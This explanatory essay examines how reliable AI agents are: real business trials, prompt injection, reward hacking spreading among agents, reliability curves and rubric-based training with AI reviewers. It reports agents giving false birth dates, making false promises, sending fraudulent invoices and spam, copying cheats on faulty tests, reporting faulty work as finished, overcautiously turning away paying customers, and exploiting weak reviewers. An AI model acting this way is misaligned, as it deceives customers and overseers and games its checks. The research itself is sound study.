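Andon Labs then opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026, managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and dealings with suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). The company also opened a café in Stockholm, where the agent in charge advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made job offers, Fortune (2026) reports.

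Agents can carry out a long series of exchanges with people, but not always well. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written itself. A clerk quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility over time off. He also said it repeatedly asked him to remove what it took for a loose coaster, which was an electrical cover fixed to the floor. He could see the mistake and ignore the request, which a supplier reading an email usually can't do.

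By September Luna had used up $40,000 of its original $100,000. High rent and wages explain some of that, so the loss is poor evidence about how Luna deals with people. Gemini also lost $6,000 at the café before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*.

Agents do far better in simulated businesses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs an imaginary vending business for a year, and some of the suppliers are adversarial, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. GPT-6 Astra finishes with an average of about $15,500 on Andon Labs' leaderboard.

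In a newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the best models each started five real businesses, each with $1,000, a bank account, email and a website. The agents had to deliver within 24 hours and were not allowed to contact strangers to make sales (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
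| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, and Astra came first by spending very little. It interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, and asked for human help 21 times. Neon asked for less help, but promised customers things it didn't have and twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms. Fable refused to give a false birth date. The agents' behaviour is more informative than the losses, because a new business rarely makes a profit in 77 hours whoever runs it, but a firm would object to an agent that refuses good customers or makes false promises.

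Two trials by Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, had looser rules and went worse. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent spent 24 hours promoting a phone app, gained five users and earned nothing. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the company gave seven agents $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible. They sent 2,797 spam emails in 72 hours and earned nothing. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model, it switched to sending strangers invoices, totalling $12,431, for work that nobody had done. The prompt invited aggressive behaviour, and a sensible firm wouldn't use it, but a human employee given the same instruction would probably know not to send those invoices.

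Agents also send unwanted messages when they have gentler goals. In the AI Village, a public project that gives agents computers, email accounts and open-ended goals, GPT-5.2 wrote to a training organisation to thank it for its teaching materials. The email, which Willison reproduces, is polite and marked "no reply needed". A program that checked whether the agent had sent a well-written email would pass this one, although nobody at the organisation had asked for it. In May 2026 AI Village also reported on a fundraising effort in which more capable agents raised less money.

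### People who set out to deceive an agent

A language model receives its manager's instructions and a stranger's email as text in the same input. Someone can therefore hide instructions in a message or a web page, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its manager. Claudius made a similar mistake with the invented vote when it acted on a claim without checking whether the person making it had any authority.

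An agent's failure rate therefore depends on who is writing to it. Suppose that one message in a thousand is hostile, that the agent obeys 5% of those, and that it reads 100 messages a day. It would then do something harmful about once every 200 days, and a month's trial would probably show nothing wrong. But once someone found a message that worked, they could send it again, both to that firm and to every other firm using the same agent. Human staff can be tricked too, but they don't all fall for the same trick at once.

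*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory experiment in which researchers tried to mislead live agents over several weeks. The agents obeyed people who had no right to instruct them and took some destructive actions.

### Agents that copy one another

Agents also have to communicate with each other when a firm divides a job among them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when one of them cheats. In 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. Writing code just to pass the faulty test was against the rules.

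When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Cheating spread among the agents even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 34% cheated too. The record may partly make cheating seem allowed and partly show agents how to do it, since it contains a way to pass a test that can't be passed without cheating.

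Warnings from honest agents were more effective if they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning about the faulty test cut the number to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents copied it even after a warning.

Most of these results come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the models differed a great deal. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second.

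A team of office agents could have the same problem without anyone deliberately introducing it. If one agent fills a gap in a price list with a guess and the file passes an automatic check, the next agent to open the file has an example of a guess being accepted.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

Srinivasan and colleagues found a different fault in teams made up entirely of Claude models. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both targets was impossible. Each person treated cost $4,000 and each one sent home cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 a patient.

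A single agent usually leaned towards catching cases. When a manager agent split the work among eight programmer agents running on the same model, the share of cases caught fell by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and by about 35 for two other recent models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop of the five models, at 3 points. So a firm can't predict how a team of copies of a model will do on a task from how one copy does alone, or from how the team does on a different task.

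Because the goals conflicted, a team that accepted missed cases to save money had made a bad choice, which isn't quite the same as a mistake. But the teams were also less careful in ways that would matter on any job. They were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. On the sepsis task, those three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. They accounted for much less of the gap on the news task.

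Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best results came from putting one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's work, and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Similarly, in Anthropic's shop, the extra chief executive was little use, but an agent with the separate job of making custom merchandise did well. A firm could adopt both fixes now at little cost.

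### Will communication be the last to become reliable?

Agents will probably become reliable at using software before they become reliable at dealing with people and other agents, at least where the other party has something to gain from deceiving them. Developers can copy a spreadsheet program exactly, but their simulated customers still differ from real ones. As agents get better at spotting deception, the people who profit from it will also look for new ways to deceive them, a problem agents don't face when using a spreadsheet.

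Simpler communication may become reliable much sooner. An agent that tells customers where their parcels are, and can refund no more than a few pounds, doesn't need to be good at judging people. A firm might safely let it work unsupervised before trusting any agent with a three-hour job in unfamiliar software, since the best agents still finish fewer than half of the workflows in OSWorld 2.0. The vending machines became profitable soon after Anthropic gave the agent better procedures and made it harder to sell at a loss, so ordinary business controls may be enough to fix some apparent failures of judgement.

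In a convincing test, researchers would randomly assign a real firm's incoming messages to agents or experienced staff for several months, and pay outsiders to try to mislead both. They would count false statements, unauthorised promises and good customers turned away, as well as money lost. If serious mistakes are rare, the trial has to be large. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent makes serious mistakes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations takes about 3,000 conversations without one.

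If agents matched the staff in such a trial but still failed at long computer workflows, communication would not be the last of the three abilities to become reliable. An agent that planned a wedding, as in Cotra's forecast, would be impressive but weaker evidence, because a single success doesn't show how often the agent would fail other couples.

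## How far a benchmark score is from reliable work

An agent that succeeds half the time at a kind of job may take from a year and a half to four years or more to reach 99%. The wait depends on how fast agents improve and on whether their failures cluster. An agent that always fails on the same few jobs is much easier to use than one that fails at random on all of them. Some jobs don't need 99% because a person can check the result in a few minutes.

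### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from a 50% time horizon to stricter ones. Suppose an agent has the same chance of ruining a task in every minute of it, counting in the minutes a person would need. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

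Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

By this formula, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would succeed on 80% of 3.9-hour tasks, 90% of 1.8-hour tasks, and 99% of tasks that take about 10 minutes. The formula came fairly close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Its 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15 minutes.

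Ord also calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, and each further nine of reliability takes about two more years. The gap between the 50% and 99% horizons is a fixed number of doublings, about six, so the delay is shorter when horizons grow faster. It would be 2.2 years at METR's post-2023 rate of 131 days per doubling, and a year and a half at the post-2024 rate of 89 days.

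Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per workflow in OSWorld 2.0. At that length, an agent would have to limit fatal errors to about one in 3,000 calls to finish 90% of the workflows, and to about one in 32,000 to finish 99%.

Ord no longer thinks the failure rate is constant. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis of METR's data which found that every AI model's failure rate fell as tasks went on. The revised formula has one more number, k:

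P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the agent is most likely to fail early. The estimates of k are mostly around 0.6 for AI models and about 0.37 for people. With k below 1, agents' estimated success rates are higher on long tasks than under the first formula, and lower on short ones. The next table compares the two formulas with METR's logistic curve for an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

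| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 48-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 10 minutes | 6% |
| Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes | 37 seconds | 20% |
| METR's logistic curve (β = 1) | 3 hours | 1.3 hours | 7 minutes | 20% |

The three curves are roughly similar where METR has plenty of data but diverge where it has little. The logistic curve fits the data slightly better, while Ord finds the curve with a falling failure rate slightly more plausible in principle. Fitted to the real data, these two curves give estimates of the 99% horizon that differ by a factor of 20. Ord concludes that the 99% horizons required for much useful work are "deeply uncertain".

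Even the published 80% horizons depend partly on the shape of the fitted curve. METR warns in its January note that its logistic curve has too few parameters to fit easy and hard tasks separately. If an agent gets better at very hard tasks, the whole curve flattens, and the agent's estimated 80% horizon can fall even though it does easy tasks as well as before.

### Do agents fail at random?

An agent with an average success rate of 50% could fail half of its attempts at every task, or every attempt at half of the tasks. GPT-5 fell between the two on METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always completed a third of them, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

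All six of METR's GPT-5 runs ended the same way on about two-thirds of those tasks. If the agent had failed at random at the rates Ord's first formula gives, that would have happened on only 3–7% of them. Its failures were therefore far from independent, and depended much on whether a task contained something it couldn't do.

This makes retrying less useful. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, a second try would raise the success rate to 75%. GPT-5's results vary on only some tasks. If it has a 50% chance on each attempt at those tasks, a second try raises its overall success rate to only 58%, and further tries can't raise it above 67%. Retrying also helps only if someone can recognise which attempt worked.

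The same pattern helps a firm that gives an agent the same job every week. The relevant measure for that firm is all-runs success, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in every one of k runs. If an agent succeeds on each task 90% of the time and its runs are independent, its all-runs success over eight runs is only 43% (0.9^8). If it instead always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, its all-runs success stays at 90% over any number of runs. GPT-5's pattern would give about 33% over eight runs, compared with 0.4% for an agent that succeeded at random half the time.

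A manager could try an agent on the firm's regular jobs, leave it the ones it gets right and take back the others. The trial would have to be longer than METR's, because an agent with a true success rate of 61% would still succeed six times out of six in about one trial in twenty. The agent would also have to cope when the manager words the request differently or a supplier changes the layout of its price list.

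### Consistency across runs and wordings

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested those conditions directly on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, five times each. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

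They concluded that two years of rapid progress in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. Agents improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the more open-ended assistant tasks. Most agents coped well with broken tools and altered formats, but many had more trouble when a request was reworded without changing its meaning, such as from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". A firm wouldn't learn of this weakness from a test that words each task only once.

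Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can do a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

The headline finding partly reflects how the researchers keep score. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is:

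consistency = (2p − 1)^2

An agent that fails all five runs gets a perfect consistency score of 1. If a better model succeeds in three of the five, the score drops to 0.04. This improvement therefore counts as a loss of consistency, although a measure that required success in all five runs would be zero in both cases. The overall reliability score also takes off points when an agent reaches the right answer by a different route or at a different cost. An auditor might care about the route, but a manager waiting for a list of suppliers probably doesn't. Agents' work may have become more dependable for users over those two years than the overall score suggests.

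Nearly half of the airline test's original 50 tasks contained errors, so the researchers used only 26. Agents looked more accurate on the clean set, and better at judging their own accuracy, because a faulty answer key makes a correct agent look overconfident. With so few airline tasks and one harness per test, the results are a better guide to what to measure than to how reliable the newest agents are. The study's latest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, are also older than those that did so well on office tasks in December.

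Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the study, expect AI to spread slowly. But METR's results for GPT-5 also support the study's main criticism, that a single average hides what a user needs to know.

### Agents that repair their mistakes

The step-by-step arithmetic assumes that every serious error is final. A programmer makes many mistakes and still delivers a working program, because crashes and failed tests reveal the mistakes and the programmer fixes them.

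An agent that makes a serious mistake once in every hundred steps would finish only 4% of 318-step jobs if it never repaired any mistakes. It would finish 73% if it noticed and repaired 90% of them, and 97% if it repaired 99%. Getting better at spotting mistakes can therefore improve reliability as much as making fewer of them.

In an essay for Redwood Research in the spring, Greenblatt argued that an agent that can always notice and undo its errors has no natural limit on the length of task it can do, so past a certain point each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the last. Greenblatt thought agents had already passed that point on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt therefore forecast 50% horizons of years or decades on such tasks, but 90% horizons of only hours or days.

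Under the constant-rate formula, an agent with a 50% horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, would have a 90% horizon of about 300 hours. Greenblatt's much wider gap between the two horizons makes sense if repair removes most of the failures that build up with length but leaves those that can ruin a job of any size. For example, an agent may misread what the user wanted or write a test that misses the fault. It can make such mistakes as easily in a short job as in a long one.

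People seem to have a similar profile. In METR's first set of timings, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but they managed over 20%. With the human k of 0.37, a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours would correspond to a 90% horizon of about 12 hours, close to what Greenblatt expects of agents.

Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier errors, but gives another possible explanation. The human figures combine people of different ability. Weaker people fail early, so those who succeed at long tasks are mostly stronger, and the average failure rate falls with task length even if nobody corrects any errors. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could also make the failure rate for agents fall with task length. GPT-5's results suggest that there is such a mixture, so a falling failure rate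 alone is weak evidence of error correction.

Agents using office software also correct their mistakes far less than they would need to for Greenblatt's argument to hold. On OSWorld 2.0 they spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors, and in the December browser study they usually reported faulty work as finished. An agent can't fix an error it hasn't noticed, and a wrong price in a spreadsheet doesn't cause a crash that would alert it.

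### OpenAI's agents on real research work

The best public figures on everyday reliability come from OpenAI, which reported in November on the jobs its own researchers hand to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share that agents completed with no human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
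| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code. Success rates probably vary just as much across different kinds of office work, so a single average for "office work" could be misleading.

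These figures are estimates of success on messy work that has no answer key. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each session succeeded, and left out sessions where the outcome was unclear. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention. The November comparison uses an updated method. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. They may have learned to pick jobs that suit agents, which would exaggerate the progress, or given better agents harder work, which would hide some of it.

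The figures allow a rough test of the formulas on real work. The second group of jobs is about twice as long as the first, so a constant failure rate would predict a success rate of 21% (0.46 squared) for October, but the actual rate was 35%. The success rate falls with length about as slowly as it does for people on METR's tasks, although this may be because researchers hand over long jobs only when they expect them to go well. Extending the same curve to shorter jobs gives 80% success at about 10 minutes, close to the 12 minutes that Naam calculated for OpenAI. So the constant-rate formula underestimates success on longer jobs and overestimates it on short ones.

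How long would agents need to get from 46% on the two-to-four-hour jobs to METR's 98% threshold? The answer depends heavily on what one assumes will continue at the pace of March to October:

- If the odds of success keep growing by the same factor, as they would under METR's logistic curve with a steady trend, agents reach 98% in about January 2029.
- If the failure rate per hour of work keeps falling by the same factor, they reach it in about February 2030.
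- If the share of failed jobs keeps falling by 30% every seven months, which is closer to Karpathy's "march of nines", they reach it in about March 2032.

All three dates come from extending a line through the same two points, so none is very trustworthy as a forecast. But they show that people who agree about recent progress can still disagree by three years about when an agent will be dependable. Automated AI research could bring all three dates forward. However, a score of 98% on the jobs researchers choose to delegate would not cover the jobs they keep for themselves.

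### How much reliability a job needs

OpenAI's researchers value these agents highly even though the agents fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour jobs. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The question was hypothetical, and interviewees also complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". Still, the answer suggests that the agents' failed work is usually either quick to spot or partly usable.

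The explanation is probably the cost of checking. Suppose a job takes a person T hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and a check that catches every failure takes c hours. If the person redoes whatever fails, the average time spent on the job is:

time = c + (1 − p) × T

For a three-hour job and a 46% success rate, a 15-minute check brings the person's average time down to 1.9 hours, saving more than an hour. If the check takes two hours, the average rises to 3.6 hours, and the person would be better off working without the agent. A researcher who can run a program and look at a graph needs only the short check, but a manager who has to reopen every supplier's website to confirm a price comparison may need the full two hours.

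People checking the work also miss some errors. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a batch of AI-generated mathematics on 6 October, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can find such an error quickly because the argument is on the page. It is harder to notice that a report omits the best supplier, because nothing in the report shows that the supplier is missing.

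Leaving an agent unsupervised makes sense, roughly, when the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost is less than the cost of checking. If a check costs £10 of someone's time and a wrong order of boxes costs £2,000, the agent has to be right 99.5% of the time. If the worst outcome is a clumsy internal note that costs £20 to fix, 50% is enough. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that act alone. They think this distinction explains why coding assistants spread widely while still imperfect, since a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect.

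A lower success rate would be acceptable if an agent could flag the work it had probably got wrong. Suppose it handles 100 orders, gets 90 right, and flags 20 as doubtful, including 8 of the 10 mistakes. A manager then checks 20 orders instead of 100, and two mistakes get through.

Agents have improved at only part of this skill. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate much better than before. But if an agent reports 90% confidence in every order and gets 90% right, the match is perfect and the manager still doesn't know which orders to check. To show that, the agent's confidence has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. On this measure, recent models generally improved on the airline tasks but not noticeably on the assistant tasks, and some of the newest got worse.

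Firms can also limit the damage from mistakes. With a spending limit of £200 per order, the agent that had to be right 99.5% of the time needs to be right only 95% of the time, as long as it can't place the same wrong order ten times. A firm could also hold outgoing emails for an hour so that someone can stop a bad one. Such limits work best for small, frequent, reversible jobs, so agents could take on these jobs several years before they can safely sign a contract.

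## Training on subjective tasks with AI reviewers

When a task has no answer key, developers can have a second language model, the reviewer, grade each attempt and then train the first model on those grades. Small models trained this way have improved at answering medical questions and writing short stories. In some experiments, they have also learned to write long, padded answers that score well but contain more mistakes. The range of subjective tasks this method can handle depends largely on how long a model can train before it starts exploiting the reviewer's weaknesses.

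### Why judging may be easier than writing

The training uses GRPO, as it does for checkable outputs, but an AI reviewer takes the place of the test suite or answer key.

The reviewer doesn't have to be better at the task than the model it grades, as long as judging the work is easier than doing it. A manager who struggles to write a tactful email to a supplier can often pick the better of two drafts.

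*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) tested whether this also holds for language models. A small model wrote several stories from the same prompt, compared every pair and picked a winner. If the winners are better on average than single stories, the model can recognise better work than it usually produces. With GPT-5.2 as the outside judge, the model's pick beat a single story more than half the time, even when the model chose from only two. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for a bigger model.

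This is encouraging, but it only shows that the model can rank the kinds of stories it already writes. Training gradually leads it to write other kinds, and it may be worse at judging those.

A rubric makes the reviewer's job easier by splitting one vague question into several narrower ones. For example, "Is this a good report on box suppliers?" can be split into questions like "Does it give a delivered price for every supplier?", which leave little room for interpretation. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked AI reviewers to distinguish medical answers approved by practitioners from versions the researchers had deliberately made worse. A rubric helped reviewers of every size, and helped the smallest most.

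### From a list of principles to a rubric for each question

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early form of this method, which Anthropic used to make its models less harmful. Researchers wrote a short list of principles. The model used these principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. These choices replaced human labels for harm, although people still judged which answers were more helpful.

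A single list can describe harmlessness in general but not what a good answer to a particular medical question contains, so Gunjal's team at the data company Scale AI gave each question its own rubric. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric gives credit for the formula, for the cautious dose and for explaining the difference, whereas a program that checked only for the formula's result would have accepted the risky dose.

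Researchers turn the reviewer's verdicts into a reward in slightly different ways. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula, which ignores the minus signs on bad criteria when it adds up the weights:

reward = (weights of good criteria met + weights of bad criteria avoided) / sum of all weights

Suppose a manager's rubric for a supplier report has a weight of 5 for listing a price for every supplier, 3 for explaining the recommendation, and −2 for quoting a price that no source supports. A report that lists every price, doesn't explain its recommendation, and quotes no unsupported prices scores (5 + 2) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.7, because avoiding the error earns 2 points.

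A report that lists every price and explains its choice, but includes one made-up price, scores (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8. Most managers would prefer the first report, but training would favour the second even if the reviewer applied the rubric perfectly, because the rubric's weights are wrong.

### Early gains from rubrics

Gunjal's team had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions, based on reference answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with OpenAI's cheap GPT-4o-mini as the reviewer. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, the medical version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on plain ratings out of ten. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the advantage was up to 7%.

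GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the larger gain may come from learning what it scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA is easier to trust because GPQA has an answer key.

In a separate comparison, the researchers trained the same model on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others:

| What the model trained on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
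| Reviewer's rating out of ten | 23.9% |
| Rating out of ten, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

AI models could write rubrics about as well as people could, but only when they had a good answer to work from. Without one, their rubrics were hardly more useful than showing the reviewer a reference answer. Many good answers to medical questions already exist, but for a task like choosing between suppliers in a firm's unwritten way, someone who knows the firm would have to supply the reference answer.

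The best results came when the reviewer read the whole rubric and gave one overall score without using a formula. In a related test, removing all the criteria about mistakes made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the AI-written criteria were too vague to catch the model's actual errors.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Mahmoud's team, also at Scale AI, studied the effects of longer training. They trained models with either a weak or a strong reviewer, and checked the results with a panel of three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that took no part in the training. The weak reviewer, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong reviewer, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

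With the weak reviewer, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. The share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the model seemed to be learning mostly how to get credit it didn't deserve. With the strong reviewer, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, showed much the same increase when trained against the weak reviewer.

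The reviewers made three kinds of mistakes, each accounting for roughly a third of the total. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, assumed an answer had made a point that it never stated, or accepted a remark on the right topic in place of the exact claim. The strong reviewer made the same kinds of mistakes in about the same proportions, but only about a seventh as often.

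A strong reviewer still didn't guarantee better answers. The panel preferred the medical model trained with the strong reviewer to the untrained one on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. The trained model's answers covered more but were less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. The rubrics had encouraged this because about 90% of their weight was for including something and less than 9% was for avoiding a fault.

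The panel's preference for the untrained model may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers told the panel to pay special attention to factual errors and to rank a short accurate answer above a longer one with several mistakes. This is sensible for medicine, but patients or doctors might give more weight to completeness. The panel agreed reasonably well with human experts on individual criteria, but the researchers didn't check its overall preferences against people's.

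They also found that a rubric can be more useful as an instruction than as a reward. With the criteria in its prompt, the untrained model scored 0.75 out of 1 on medical questions, far higher than any of their trained models scored without the criteria. This is partly because many criteria contain the facts the answer needs. Still, a manager who can write down what a good supplier report must include should probably start by giving the agent that list.

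### Changing the criteria as training goes on

Motwani's team found the same problem in fiction. With a fixed rubric, the training score rose almost to its maximum while the stories showed no consistent improvement. When the team trained models on one criterion at a time, such as a coherent plot, the stories improved overall for about 100 steps and then got worse, though they kept improving on that criterion.

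The researchers therefore added a criterion to the rubric every 100 steps and gave the newest criterion half of the total weight. The reviewer, a frozen copy of the original model, also compared stories in pairs instead of scoring each one. Comparing pairs keeps the reviewer useful for longer, because it still has to choose between two stories that would both get full marks. With these changes, the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, whereas models trained on a fixed rubric levelled off after a few hundred.

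Three professional annotators then compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote each story. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that AI review can improve subjective work, because people made the final comparison and the reviewer was no stronger than the model it trained.

Training still helped less than using a larger model. The untrained model beat one twice its size in 12% of comparisons, and training raised that to 40%. The researchers also had to write the criteria by hand, which is easier for short stories than for a job with many unwritten rules.

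### Using two reviewers

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained another small Qwen model five times, each with a different reviewer but the same rubrics. The model scored 25.7% on HealthBench before training and between 29.6% and 33.9% afterward, depending on the reviewer.

Averaging two reviewers' scores worked less well than using the better reviewer alone. Models trained with each reviewer in one pair scored 29.6% and 33.8%, while a model trained on the pair's average scored 30.7%. When the researchers ignored the roughly 5% of attempts on which the two reviewers disagreed most, the score rose to 34.7%. A model trained with a different pair reached 36.4%, the best result, when the researchers also gave more weight to whichever reviewer was more certain. They measured certainty by how widely each reviewer spread its probability across the possible ratings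 from 1 to 5.

The best model still came first when an AI reviewer from another company regraded the answers. But the method's results depend heavily on how much disagreement the researchers allow. In a smaller trial of the first pair, only one of the four limits on disagreement they tried did better than keeping every attempt. On the science test, the gain over the best single reviewer was too small to distinguish from chance.

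In further runs, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.61% of the attempts that the researchers dropped. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. Under the rubric, the answer had to be no, but the model answered that overriding her refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated this answer 4.99 out of 5, while a DeepSeek model gave it 1.96.

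If the disagreements came from random error, each reviewer would have been the more generous one about half the time. Averaging cancels random errors, but when only one reviewer is too generous, half the undeserved credit remains. This is probably why dropping the cases where the reviewers disagreed worked better than averaging.

The average score improved, but in HealthBench conversations about genuine emergencies, where good answers matter most, the untrained model did better than all seven trained models that the researchers examined.

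### How much error training can tolerate

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) report the result most favourable to cheap reviewers in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They screened 52 AI models as reviewers and used 12 of them to train small Qwen models on medical questions. They also used some of the 12 for training on legal and financial questions. Three leading models then graded the trained models. The table shows scores on the harder HealthBench questions for two sizes of trained model.

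| Reviewer | Agreement with the leading models | 8-billion-parameter model | 1.7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 16% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 34% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81% | 28% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 34% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 8% | 6% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 29% | 19% |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 21% | 3% |

Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, disagreed with the leading models about a fifth of the time, but training with it produced some of the best results. Across all three subjects, models trained with it scored on average about one percentage point below those trained with the best reviewer tested. Grading 1,000 tasks with Gemma cost about $0.45, compared with $133 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

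But the cheap reviewers produced very different results. Qwen3 8B agreed with the leading models 77% of the time, yet every model trained with it became worse than before. LFM2, whose verdicts were little better than chance, slightly helped the larger model and ruined the smaller one, whose answers shrank from about 800 tokens to one. A developer who chose a reviewer by agreement rate alone would have picked Qwen3 8B over Qwen3 Next 80B and got a much worse model.

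### Random errors and exploitable ones

Mahmoud's and Plesner's teams seem to disagree about whether a developer can safely use a weak reviewer. Much of the disagreement may come from the difference between reviewer errors that the model being trained can't predict and those it can learn to cause.

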